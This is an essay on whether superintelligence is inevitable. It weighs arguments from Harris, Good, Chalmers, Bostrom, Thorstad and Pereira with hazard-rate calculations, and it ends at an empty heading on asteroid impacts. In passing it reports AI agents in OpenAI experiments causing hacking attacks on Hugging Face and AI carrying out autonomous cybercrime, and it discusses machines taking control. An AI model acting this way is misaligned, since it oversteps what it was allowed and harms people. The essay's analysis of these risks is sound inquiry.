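# Is superintelligence inevitable, and how does it compare with everyday and rare threats?

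## The claim that superintelligence is inevitable, and the reply to it

Superintelligence means a machine intellect far beyond the most capable humans in almost every field of thought. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a lower bar. It means AI at least as capable as an average person across intellectual tasks. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but some philosophers, AI researchers and heads of AI companies hold that one is inevitable unless something stops technological development first. Critics reply that nobody knows whether or when such a machine could exist, whereas people have measured the rates of familiar dangers.

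The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris gave one of the best-known short statements of the claim in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk at the TEDSummit conference in June 2016. Harris asked the audience to picture two doors. Behind one, progress in intelligent machines stops for good. Given how much people value intelligence and automation, Harris could think of few things that would stop it, such as a full-scale nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact. He said that "something would have to destroy civilization as we know it." Behind the other door, machines keep improving year after year until they surpass their makers and start to improve themselves. The mathematician I. J. Good called this last stage an intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a better one and capability rises quickly.

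Harris says that anyone who doubts that the second door leads to superintelligence must reject one of three premises. The first is that intelligence is information processing in physical systems. Brains are made only of atoms, so matter can do it. The second is that people will keep improving their machines, because they want to cure Alzheimer's and cancer and to understand economies and the climate better. The third is that human intelligence is far below the maximum possible. The scale that runs from a chicken through ordinary people to the mathematician John von Neumann very likely extends far beyond him. Even a machine no smarter than a team of university researchers would do about 20,000 years of their work in a week, because electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones.

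Davey (2016) writes in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary on the Future of Life Institute's website, that accepting these premises is enough to recognise that superintelligence is inevitable. The premises do not quite establish this. Harris adds that the pace is irrelevant, since "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone", but this is mathematically wrong. If each year's improvement is half the size of the last, progress never stops, yet the total never exceeds twice the first year's improvement, and human level could lie above that. A high limit on what machines could do in principle does not fix the argument, because it does not guarantee how far people's methods will take them.

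People could also keep improving machines in general, including better chips and weather models, and still decline to build a superintelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the word "defeater" for anything that stops people or machines from using their capacity to build intelligent systems, including disinclination, active prevention, and disaster. Harris considers only disaster, because he thinks intelligence is too valuable for anyone to refuse. He may be right, but this is a prediction about people's choices and does not follow from any facts about atoms.

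In 2016, the usual reassurance was that superintelligence was 50 or 100 years away. In January 2026, Dario Amodei reported in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI models were making progress on unsolved mathematical problems and that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. In August, Borretti (2026) rejected the claim of inevitability in *On Inevitability*, but wrote that AI had gone from barely stringing a sentence together to autonomous cybercrime in only five years. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the engineer Jacob Coxon had left Amodei's company, Anthropic, accusing AI firms of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

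### The reply in numbered form

Critics can grant all of this progress and still argue as follows:

1. Known threats, whether everyday ones such as car accidents or rare ones such as asteroid impacts, have rates that people have measured or can work out from measurements.
2. Superintelligence has no measured rate.
3. Its timing is uncertain, and so is its feasibility.
4. Therefore nobody should treat it as certain.
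5. Nor should anybody rank it above the known threats.

A rate here means a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A known risk can serve as a baseline risk for comparison with other risks. People usually want to compare the baseline with the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects.

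The best published case for distinguishing measured from unmeasured threats is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. Such a set of similar past cases is called a reference class. Nobody has one for asteroids large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but the system is purely physical, so scientists can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. For extinction from AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find neither past cases nor a usable theory, so they regard probability estimates as guesses. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median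 AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Track records cannot show who is right either. If one forecaster gave the true probability of every event, and another did the same but never went below 1%, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart by the logarithmic score, a standard scoring rule. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus answers that published probabilities at least let everyone see who predicts AI progress well. That works for milestones, which come often enough to score, but not for extinction.

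The essay makes a strong case against precise estimates of extinction risk, but it bears much less on whether superintelligence will come. Narayanan and Kapoor even agree with a 96% forecast on Metaculus of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, because the question measures parity by graduate exams, which they think are a poor guide to real work. The computer scientist Cal Newport challenges feasibility more directly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, arguing that nobody knows how to create such machines or whether they are possible, and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk Maciej Cegłowski gave four months after Harris's, opens by contrasting intelligence with nuclear physics. In 1945, physicists at Los Alamos checked whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere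 on fire. They could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas nobody has laws of that kind for intelligence.

Newport also dismisses the idea that models will program better versions of themselves, calling it an old futurist story. His doubt is harder to support now than it would have been in 2016, because Amodei reports that AI writes much of Anthropic's code and already speeds up work on the next generation of models. This AI does not improve itself unaided, but it already does part of the process that Good described.

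If the critics are right about the uncertainty, nobody should treat superintelligence as certain. That doesn't mean it should rank low, because a missing rate is different from a low rate. It gives no more reason to put superintelligence below asteroids than above them. Bostrom observes in *Existential Risks* that wars, droughts and epidemics have struck many times, and that people learned to manage them by trial and error. An existential catastrophe allows no second trial, so most threats of this kind have no measured frequency, and a rule of attending only to threats that have one would exclude them before anyone had examined them.

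*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the nonprofit research foundation AI Futures Project, makes the same objection using the example of March 2020, when some observers noted that COVID-19 cases were growing exponentially and others answered that the world seldom changes fast and that a pandemic still required unproven assumptions. One case proves little, and the group also mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, which came to nothing. Its stronger point is that the risk from some familiar threats is uncertain too. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ranges from 16% to 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a government that restricts people because of a probability owes them a justification, so the burden falls on whoever wants restrictions. That argument is about legitimacy, and someone could accept it and still think the danger is large.

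*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gives the dispute a mathematical form. By Bayes's rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival theory is true. Tracking data on an asteroid separate the theories sharply, so astronomers who began far apart end up in agreement. Another quiet year of AI development is about as probable on the theory that superintelligence would kill everyone as on the theory that it would not. The ratio is close to 1, so someone who began at 1% stays near 1%, and someone who began at 50% stays near 50%.

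The same essay also claims that even a thousand quiet years would never settle the matter. This is too strong, because quiet years are uninformative only while the dangerous machine does not exist. Under a theory that gives existing machines a 10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, ten quiet years have a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A rival theory that predicts no danger gives them a probability of 100%, so ten quiet years favor the rival by almost three to one.

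### Four questions that both sides run together

Much of the quarrel comes from treating these as one question:

- **Whether:** will anyone ever build superintelligence?
- **When** will they build it?
- **How transformative** would it be for the economy, science and ordinary life?
- **How dangerous** would it be?

People can believe that superintelligence will come without believing that its date is fixed. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, whose researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but want to delay it until 2040. Even a known date would leave the size and speed of the change uncertain. Amodei thinks AI more capable than everyone may be only one or two years away in a technical sense, but that many of its effects on society may take a few years longer.

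People who expect enormous change can still disagree about the danger. Amodei expects a century of scientific and economic progress within a decade and says humanity's odds are good if people act carefully. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, also think AI more capable than any human could come soon. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops such AI this decade.

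Newport doubts that superintelligence is possible but still thinks pursuing it is harmful. He cites OpenAI's experiments with AI agents in the summer of 2026, which led to hacking attacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On this view, the risk comes from companies that cut corners as they compete for something they may never achieve.

Comparing superintelligence with baseline risks requires an estimate of how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe in a given period. This is roughly the probability that someone builds it in that period, multiplied by the probability that it then causes the catastrophe. MIRI's warning concerns only the second of these probabilities. If, to use invented figures, the chance of someone building it were 10% per decade and the chance of catastrophe afterwards were 10%, the risk would be 1% per decade, or about one in a thousand per year.

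Harris and the critics are addressing different questions here. Harris calls any appeal to the time horizon "a total non sequitur", and he is right that a distant date would not make the machine safe. Nobody knows how long the safety work will take, so even 50 years might be too short. But baseline risks are stated as chances per year, so comparing superintelligence with them requires some estimate of when it might arrive.

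### Three meanings of "inevitable"

In its weakest sense, "inevitable" means certain given unlimited time. If an event has a constant annual hazard rate *h*, the chance that it happens within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 1% per year, that is 63% after a century and more than 99.99% after a thousand years. Almost anything is inevitable in this sense. Borretti's example is human extinction, which thermodynamics eventually guarantees, but which nobody considers urgent for that reason.

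Harris's two doors amount to a race between two such rates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving and a disaster that permanently ends technology has a 0.01% chance. Superintelligence then comes first about 99% of the time. But this assumes that its yearly chance of arriving doesn't fall. If that chance started at 10% and halved every year, the chance of superintelligence ever arriving would be less than 19%.

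A stronger claim is that superintelligence is very likely within a stated period. Borretti calls this "n-inevitable", where *n* is a number of years. MIRI's researchers come close to this claim. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Claims with dates are useful because they can be proved wrong, but they depend on forecasts, which can reflect the forecasters' existing beliefs. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used surveys of AI researchers to argue for human-level machine intelligence by about mid-century. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), belief in a coming "singularity" was so common in that community that it probably shaped the answers.

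The third meaning is that nobody has the power to choose otherwise. Harris shifts to this meaning when he says that "there's no brake to pull", and Amodei holds that powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the *New York Times* in 2019, "Technology happens because it is possible", a line that opens Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable*. Legislators have made this assumption too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal telling those who wanted a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

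Several critics regard the claim that superintelligence is inevitable as rhetoric that serves the companies. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects that executives describe technological development as a natural force when it is a series of human decisions. According to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), essays by Altman and Amodei present the choices of particular firms and investors as the result of a historical logic that nobody chose. These are fair descriptions of the language, but the claim could still be true even if it serves the companies.

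Borretti disputes the claim on factual grounds. By his count, two frontier companies in one city do the leading work. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars and rely on a small pool of people who move between employers. He argues that such a concentrated industry should be easier to stop than the spread of nuclear weapons, which even North Korea acquired. Amodei answers that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody can enforce an agreement on them. Borretti thinks China's leaders can understand the danger as well as anyone and have the same interest in surviving it. Amodei does see one way to gain time, which is to deny autocracies advanced chips for a few years and use the lead to build more carefully. If that would work, governments have at least some choice about when superintelligence arrives.

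## Philosophical arguments that superintelligence will be built

The best-known philosophical argument for superintelligence appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought this intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

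Others had already expected machines to overtake people. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Turing's 1951 remark that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Good added a mechanism, which Muehlhauser dates to 1959. But the mechanism starts only once the first ultraintelligent machine exists, and it gives no reason to think that anyone will build one. Good thought it "more probable than not" that one would be built within the twentieth century, but none was.

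### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing steps. He uses "AI" for human-level AI or better. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This is a very high bar, and a machine could far outdo every expert in almost every field without clearing it. The argument runs:

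1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" covers all three steps, so it also means within centuries, loosely speaking. Chalmers chose these limits to be cautious. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had once predicted a singularity by 2021. Both dates have passed. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half.

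The limits also give the conclusion much of its content. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers responds to the economist Robin Hanson, who thought the conclusion was too weak to matter because people would reach AI++ levels anyway as culture accumulated and IQ scores kept rising by about three points per decade. Chalmers answers that three centuries of rising scores would add 90 points, which might produce AI+ levels of intelligence but nothing like the gap between a human and a mouse.

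His main argument for the first premise concerns brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He argues that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that such an emulation would be AI. He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. The first step relies on the biological view that every organ seems to consist of parts that follow laws. The second relies on the idea that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes.

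Several philosophers reject one of these steps. J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human thought goes beyond what any algorithm can do. Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't require the AI to be an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks the brain uses unusual quantum processes, but engineers might be able to use them too. John Searle argued that a perfect emulation might still understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. Another possible objection is that some non-physical process drives the brain and nobody can copy it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled.

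The argument is weaker on timing. When the commentator Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate in time, Chalmers allowed until the end of this century for simulating cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". They make the premise plausible, but they don't show that the conclusion is inevitable.

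Chalmers also argues from evolution. Blind selection produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets. Everyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so they can infer little about the difficulty from that fact. Chalmers accepted the point in part and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

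That makes the argument depend more on emulation, which fits badly with the second premise. Chalmers supports that premise by saying that someone will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Emulation isn't clearly such a method, because making a copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original. Chalmers replies that emulated brains on fast hardware would help researchers find an extendible method. Machine learning would be a more direct route, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training, and AI companies have taken this route. Emulation now matters mainly as evidence that human-level AI is possible.

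The third premise is a stricter version of Good's argument. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount δ. If each machine can build another that is at least δ more intelligent than itself, enough steps will lead to AI++. The argument requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Most of the later dispute is about this thesis.

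### What "absent defeaters" excuses

Disaster is the simplest of Chalmers's three kinds of defeater. His example is a nuclear war that sets technology back enormously. Disinclination can affect the machines as well as the people who build them. Active prevention could be legal, financial or military.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence, absent defeaters. This would be an empty claim if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, since it is equally true that there will be perpetual motion unless something prevents it. Chalmers replies that he defines a defeater more narrowly, as something that stops people from using a capacity they have, so the argument makes a real claim about what people are able to do.

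Suppose superintelligence has not been built by the year 2500. Centuries of failed peacetime attempts by well-funded laboratories would refute the argument, but a treaty banning the research would not. So the argument can be refuted, and the defence succeeds to that extent. The result is less clear if the laboratories gave up because the next machine needed more electricity than the world could generate. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that resource limits could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there, and says the difference "will not matter much for our purposes".

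Whether shortages count as defeaters matters a great deal for an inevitability claim, because shortages of chips, energy and money are among the most likely reasons for progress to stall. A defender who may call every shortage a defeater can excuse almost any failure. Defenders can avoid this by saying in advance what counts as favourable circumstances, for example spending 1% of the world's economic output for a century. Failure despite that spending would then count against the argument.

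Even after this repair, the conclusion remains conditional. Chalmers says that facts about AI cannot rule out defeaters, and he thinks the most likely ones are motivational, meaning disinclination and prevention. AI+ systems might also decline to build successors, perhaps because they see that doing so is not in their interests. However, Chalmers doubts that prevention could last indefinitely. When he put the question to cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

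Luke Muehlhauser defended the argument with tighter deadlines in the first draft of a book on ethics and superintelligence. He allowed 150 years for human-level AI, two decades for each later step and two centuries for the whole. One reader asked whether he had chosen these numbers because they were just long enough to sound conservative. His list of disasters that could stop progress includes supervolcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, cosmic rays, climate change, pandemics, nuclear and biological war, and an explosion of nanotechnology. He thought a long-term lack of interest in building such AI was unlikely, because people are curious and human-level AI would give its creators power. He thought efforts to prevent it were hardly more likely to succeed, because humanity had failed to stop the development of more powerful nuclear weapons even after seeing what they could do.

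The draft's argument depends mostly on these two judgements, and the support for them is thin. Nuclear weapons are a single case, and governments have held back some other technologies. Disinclination looks unlikely if one willing builder is enough, but more likely if building a frontier system takes hundreds of billions of dollars, as Borretti says it does. The natural disasters on the list matter less than their prominence suggests, because they would have to strike within two centuries. As an invented example, if the chance of a disaster capable of stopping technology were 0.01% per year, the chance of one in that time would be about 2%.

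### Bostrom's conjecture, and "given enough time"

A broader argument treats superintelligence as one technology among many. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture, which says that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* states the idea more loosely, covering all capabilities the laws of physics allow rather than only important basic ones, and so claims more than Bostrom did.

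Bostrom's condition concerns science and technology in general, so a permanent ban on AI research wouldn't meet his exception as long as other research continued, although it would be a defeater for Chalmers. Bostrom argues that neglected technologies get easier to develop, because better instruments and better understanding in neighbouring fields either open an indirect route or make the direct one so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. A ban on superintelligence would therefore have to hold while superintelligence became easier to build every decade.

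This is a serious difficulty for any ban, but Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere. His shorter essay, also called *The Future of Humanity*, suggests how the second case could happen. In the past, a country that stopped its own growth fell behind others that did not, but a single world order would have no outside competitors. Technological progress might make a forbidden machine easier to build, but it could also improve surveillance, which might help the world order enforce its rules and catch the builders.

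Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. Even if the conjecture is true and superintelligence is possible, it follows only that people will one day be able to build it.

The shorter essay challenges sceptics about future technologies to say whether they doubt that something is feasible or only that it will come soon. Would they still say never after fifty years, two hundred years or ten thousand? The challenge is fair, but a long time doesn't guarantee an event. Let h(t) be the hazard rate at time t. In a short interval dt the event fails to happen with probability 1 − h(t) dt, which is nearly exp(−h(t) dt). Multiplying these together over all future time gives

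chance that the event ever happens = 1 − exp(−∫ h(t) dt).

Whether the event is certain to happen eventually depends on whether the integral, the total hazard over all future time, is infinite. With a constant rate it is, so the event is certain. But an inevitable event can take so long to happen that it is almost irrelevant to anyone alive today. At a constant 0.01% per year, the chance is 0.5% after fifty years, 2% after two hundred and 63% after ten thousand. The median wait is ln 2 / 0.0001, or about 6,900 years.

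If the yearly rate falls quickly enough, its total over all time is finite, and the chance that superintelligence is ever built stays below 100%. For example, a rate that starts at 2% per year and halves about every 35 years has a total of about 1, which gives a chance of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. A rate of 1/(100 + t), where t is in years, starts at 1% per year and also falls towards zero, but slowly enough that its total is infinite. The chance then reaches 90% after 900 years and keeps climbing towards 100%.

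So "given enough time" assumes that the yearly chance doesn't fall too fast. It might fall if each advance were harder than the last, or if a world government became better at enforcing a ban. The formula also leaves out the possibility, raised by Harris, that disaster could come first. If superintelligence is not feasible, the yearly chance is always zero, so someone who is 80% confident that it is feasible can be at most 80% confident that it will ever exist.

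### Is there one thing that explodes?

Good and Chalmers write as if intelligence were a single quantity that machines can have more or less of. Many people doubt this, and a measure that works for humans may mean little for a machine with different strengths. Chalmers therefore restates the argument without relying on the concept of intelligence. This version needs a capacity G that lets systems with more of it build systems with still more. It also needs a capacity H that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. G might be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can create systems with more G than they have, then unless something prevents it, G will grow explosively and H will rise too.

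This answers the objection, but the link then needs separate evidence for each capacity. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and expects intelligence to correlate better with calculation than with wisdom. A machine could be superhuman at programming and mediocre at politics. If superintelligence means outdoing people in almost every field, the link has to hold in almost all of them.

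Other critics say that the argument omits something essential. In the 2012 symposium, Susan Greenfield pointed to understanding, Francis Heylighen to embodiment and Chris Nunn to culture. Chalmers replied that designers can add these, for instance by giving the AI a robotic body and surrounding it with other intelligent systems. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be centred on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about. These are good replies to doubts about whether superintelligence is possible, but the additions would make the project larger, which matters for a claim that superintelligence will arrive by a certain date.

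### Can the growth last?

By Chalmers's count, seven of the 26 commentaries rejected the singularity outright, and only three of those engaged with his premises in detail. He was disappointed that nobody concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that the argument might depend on it. One of the sceptics, Drew McDermott, did object that ever-smaller improvements reach a limit, an objection that also applies to Harris's argument. Chalmers replied that his definitions already require each improvement to be at least δ. That is correct, but it leaves open whether machines can keep making improvements of that size.

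A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied Good's argument by defining a superteacher as one who surpasses all existing teachers. Because teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion." That plainly wouldn't happen, perhaps because pupils' brains can only take in so much. Defenders of Good's argument have to show that designing AI has no similar limit.

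The philosopher David Thorstad thinks they have not shown it. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He denies that there is good evidence for a long period of accelerating growth after that, and gives five reasons:

- **Burden of proof.** The claim is extraordinary, so it requires extraordinary evidence. In 1960 a famous model of population growth implied that the number of people would become infinite by 2026.
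- **Ideas get harder to find.** Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because companies made up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.
- **Bottlenecks.** If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.
- **Physical limits.** Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat.
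- **Weak returns to computing power.** In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

Thorstad also attacks the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had pointed out that a small difference between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer and the average person to design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the dawn of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms are sound, and they show that Chalmers did not establish the thesis, but they do not show that it is false. Thorstad's own wording moved toward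 this weaker claim. The abstract of the working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022), called the growth assumptions "implausible", and the published abstract calls them "undersupported".

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes some of these reasons easier to test. It models whether AI progress could still accelerate without more chips or human researchers, given diminishing returns and bottlenecks in AI research. In the model, acceleration requires both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing power) to improve fast enough. Improving efficiency alone fails because the tasks that only humans can do hold up progress, while improving capability alone fails because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

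Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on capability and efficiency research are both above 1, which means that doubling the total research effort more than doubles what it yields. Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations.

This weakens Thorstad's second and third reasons as general objections. AI can increase research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. Bottlenecks can also shrink. If the share of the work that engineers cannot speed up falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the maximum speedup rises from ten times to a hundred. But an efficiency return of 1.07 is so close to the threshold that the evidence favours neither side. The model also leaves out the computing power that companies need for experiments and training new models, which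 could be another bottleneck.

Later evidence has weakened the fifth reason most. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that rises exponentially. The evaluation group METR has since produced one, the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. According to Tadepalli, this length has doubled every four to seven months. The trend shows that gains in performance need not be linear, but it doesn't show that improvement sustains itself, because task length is not intelligence, and computing power and research spending grew quickly over the same period.

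Recent work supports Thorstad on the most extreme scenarios. Yudkowsky once imagined AI researchers whose speed doubles after two years, again after one year, then after six months and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time, meaning the time one trip around the feedback loop takes, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every new model took at least a month to build, growth couldn't reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvements were.

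Ord also finds that growth can be explosive without becoming infinite in finite time. If capability A grows at a rate f(A), the time it takes to become infinite is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. This integral is finite for f(A) = A² but infinite for f(A) = A log A, even though A still grows faster than any exponential in the second case. Very rapid change therefore remains possible even if a literal singularity is refuted. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on the philosophical critics, similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems in ways that matter for safety. Nobody has yet observed self-improvement over the long run, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations do not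 imply sustained acceleration.

An earlier critic tried to find the limits inside the machine. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* modelled the growth of intelligence as the effort applied to improving a system, divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises with intelligence I and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, lets recalcitrance rise as well:

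dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d).

As I grows, the right-hand side approaches the constant a/c, so intelligence rises in a straight line instead of exploding. Benthall then takes prediction as an essential part of intelligence and lists four ways to get better at it. A system can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can start from better assumptions, but it cannot choose them intelligently without data. It can also get more data, but only by interacting with the outside world.

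Benthall says that the argument is "not decisive", and it falls short of the refutation he promises in his subtitle. A ceiling at perfect accuracy limits only systems that are already close to it. The analysis is most persuasive about a program that improves itself in isolation, but AI companies keep giving their models new chips and data.

Neither critic shows that superintelligence will never exist. Even linear growth eventually passes any fixed level. Thorstad calculates that growth of 2% per year would take almost 350 years to multiply intelligence a thousandfold. He correctly uses this to show that ordinary exponential growth is too slow for an intelligence explosion, but 350 years is still "within centuries". The objections to growth mainly weaken Chalmers's claim of "soon after". They threaten his conclusion itself only if growth levels off before machines far surpass people, and nobody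 knows where it would level off.

### The argument that superintelligence will never exist

In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Pereira (2017) argues the opposite, based on the fact that his readers are human. This kind of anthropic reasoning treats one's own existence as evidence. Suppose half of all galaxies contain a thousand inhabited planets each and the other half contain one each. Someone who doesn't know which kind of galaxy they live in should be about 99.9% confident that it is the crowded kind, because nearly everyone lives in one of those.

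The argument uses what Bostrom called the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, which here means everyone they might have turned out to be. Mice and other animals greatly outnumber humans, so Pereira weights each mind by how much conscious experience it has, which might make human experience typical. Pereira then argues that if anyone creates one superintelligence, many will follow, and their experience would far exceed all human experience. That would make human experience atypical, but people should expect their own experience to be typical, so Pereira concludes that humans will probably not create a superintelligence.

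A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect would be. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the theory that superintelligences will have 99.9% of all experience. The chance of finding oneself human is one in a thousand on that theory and close to 1 on the rival theory. By Bayes's rule, the 50% falls to about 0.1%, without any evidence about computers.

Many philosophers see such power in an argument as a warning sign. Ten thousand years ago, when there were about five million people, one of them could have argued in the same way that the world would never hold billions, and would have been wrong. Pereira answers with a thought experiment borrowed from the philosopher John Leslie. Experimenters give emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand in a later one. If everyone with an emerald bets on being in the later century, five thousand win and only three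 lose. But Leslie's people do not know which century they live in, whereas everyone today knows that superintelligence does not exist yet. Pereira returned to this objection in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) and called it "a little strained", because separating observers by date makes the reference class arbitrary. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) reports that there is no consensus on which reference class to use.

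A rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, removes the effect. Under this rule, one's existence favours theories with more observers. In the example, the superintelligent future contains a thousand times as much experience, so it gets a thousand times the weight. This cancels the one-in-a-thousand chance of being human, and the estimate returns to 50%. In 2012 Chalmers said he was fairly sympathetic to this rule. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* criticises it, and the bibliography *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* lists papers on both sides. Because the result changes from 0.1% to 50% depending on the choice of a disputed rule, the argument is a poor basis for confidence in either direction.

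Pereira's argument also requires superintelligences to be conscious, because it assumes that we are typical of conscious observers, and unconscious machines would not count among them. According to *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024), the evidence does not settle whether AI could be conscious, and won't any time soon. Chalmers's argument does not require consciousness, because he measures intelligence by behaviour. Even if all of Pereira's premises are true, they show only that some obstacle to superintelligence probably exists. One obstacle he suggests is that people destroy themselves first.

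## What the natural record says about disasters that could stop technology

Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions appear on most lists of things that could stop superintelligence, including Harris's and Muehlhauser's. Both have happened often enough for scientists to estimate their frequency. But the inevitability claim depends on the yearly chance of a natural disaster large enough to end technological development for good. Nobody has ever seen such a disaster, so the evidence for its rate comes from the frequency of smaller ones and from the fact that humans have survived so far.

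### How often large asteroids hit Earth

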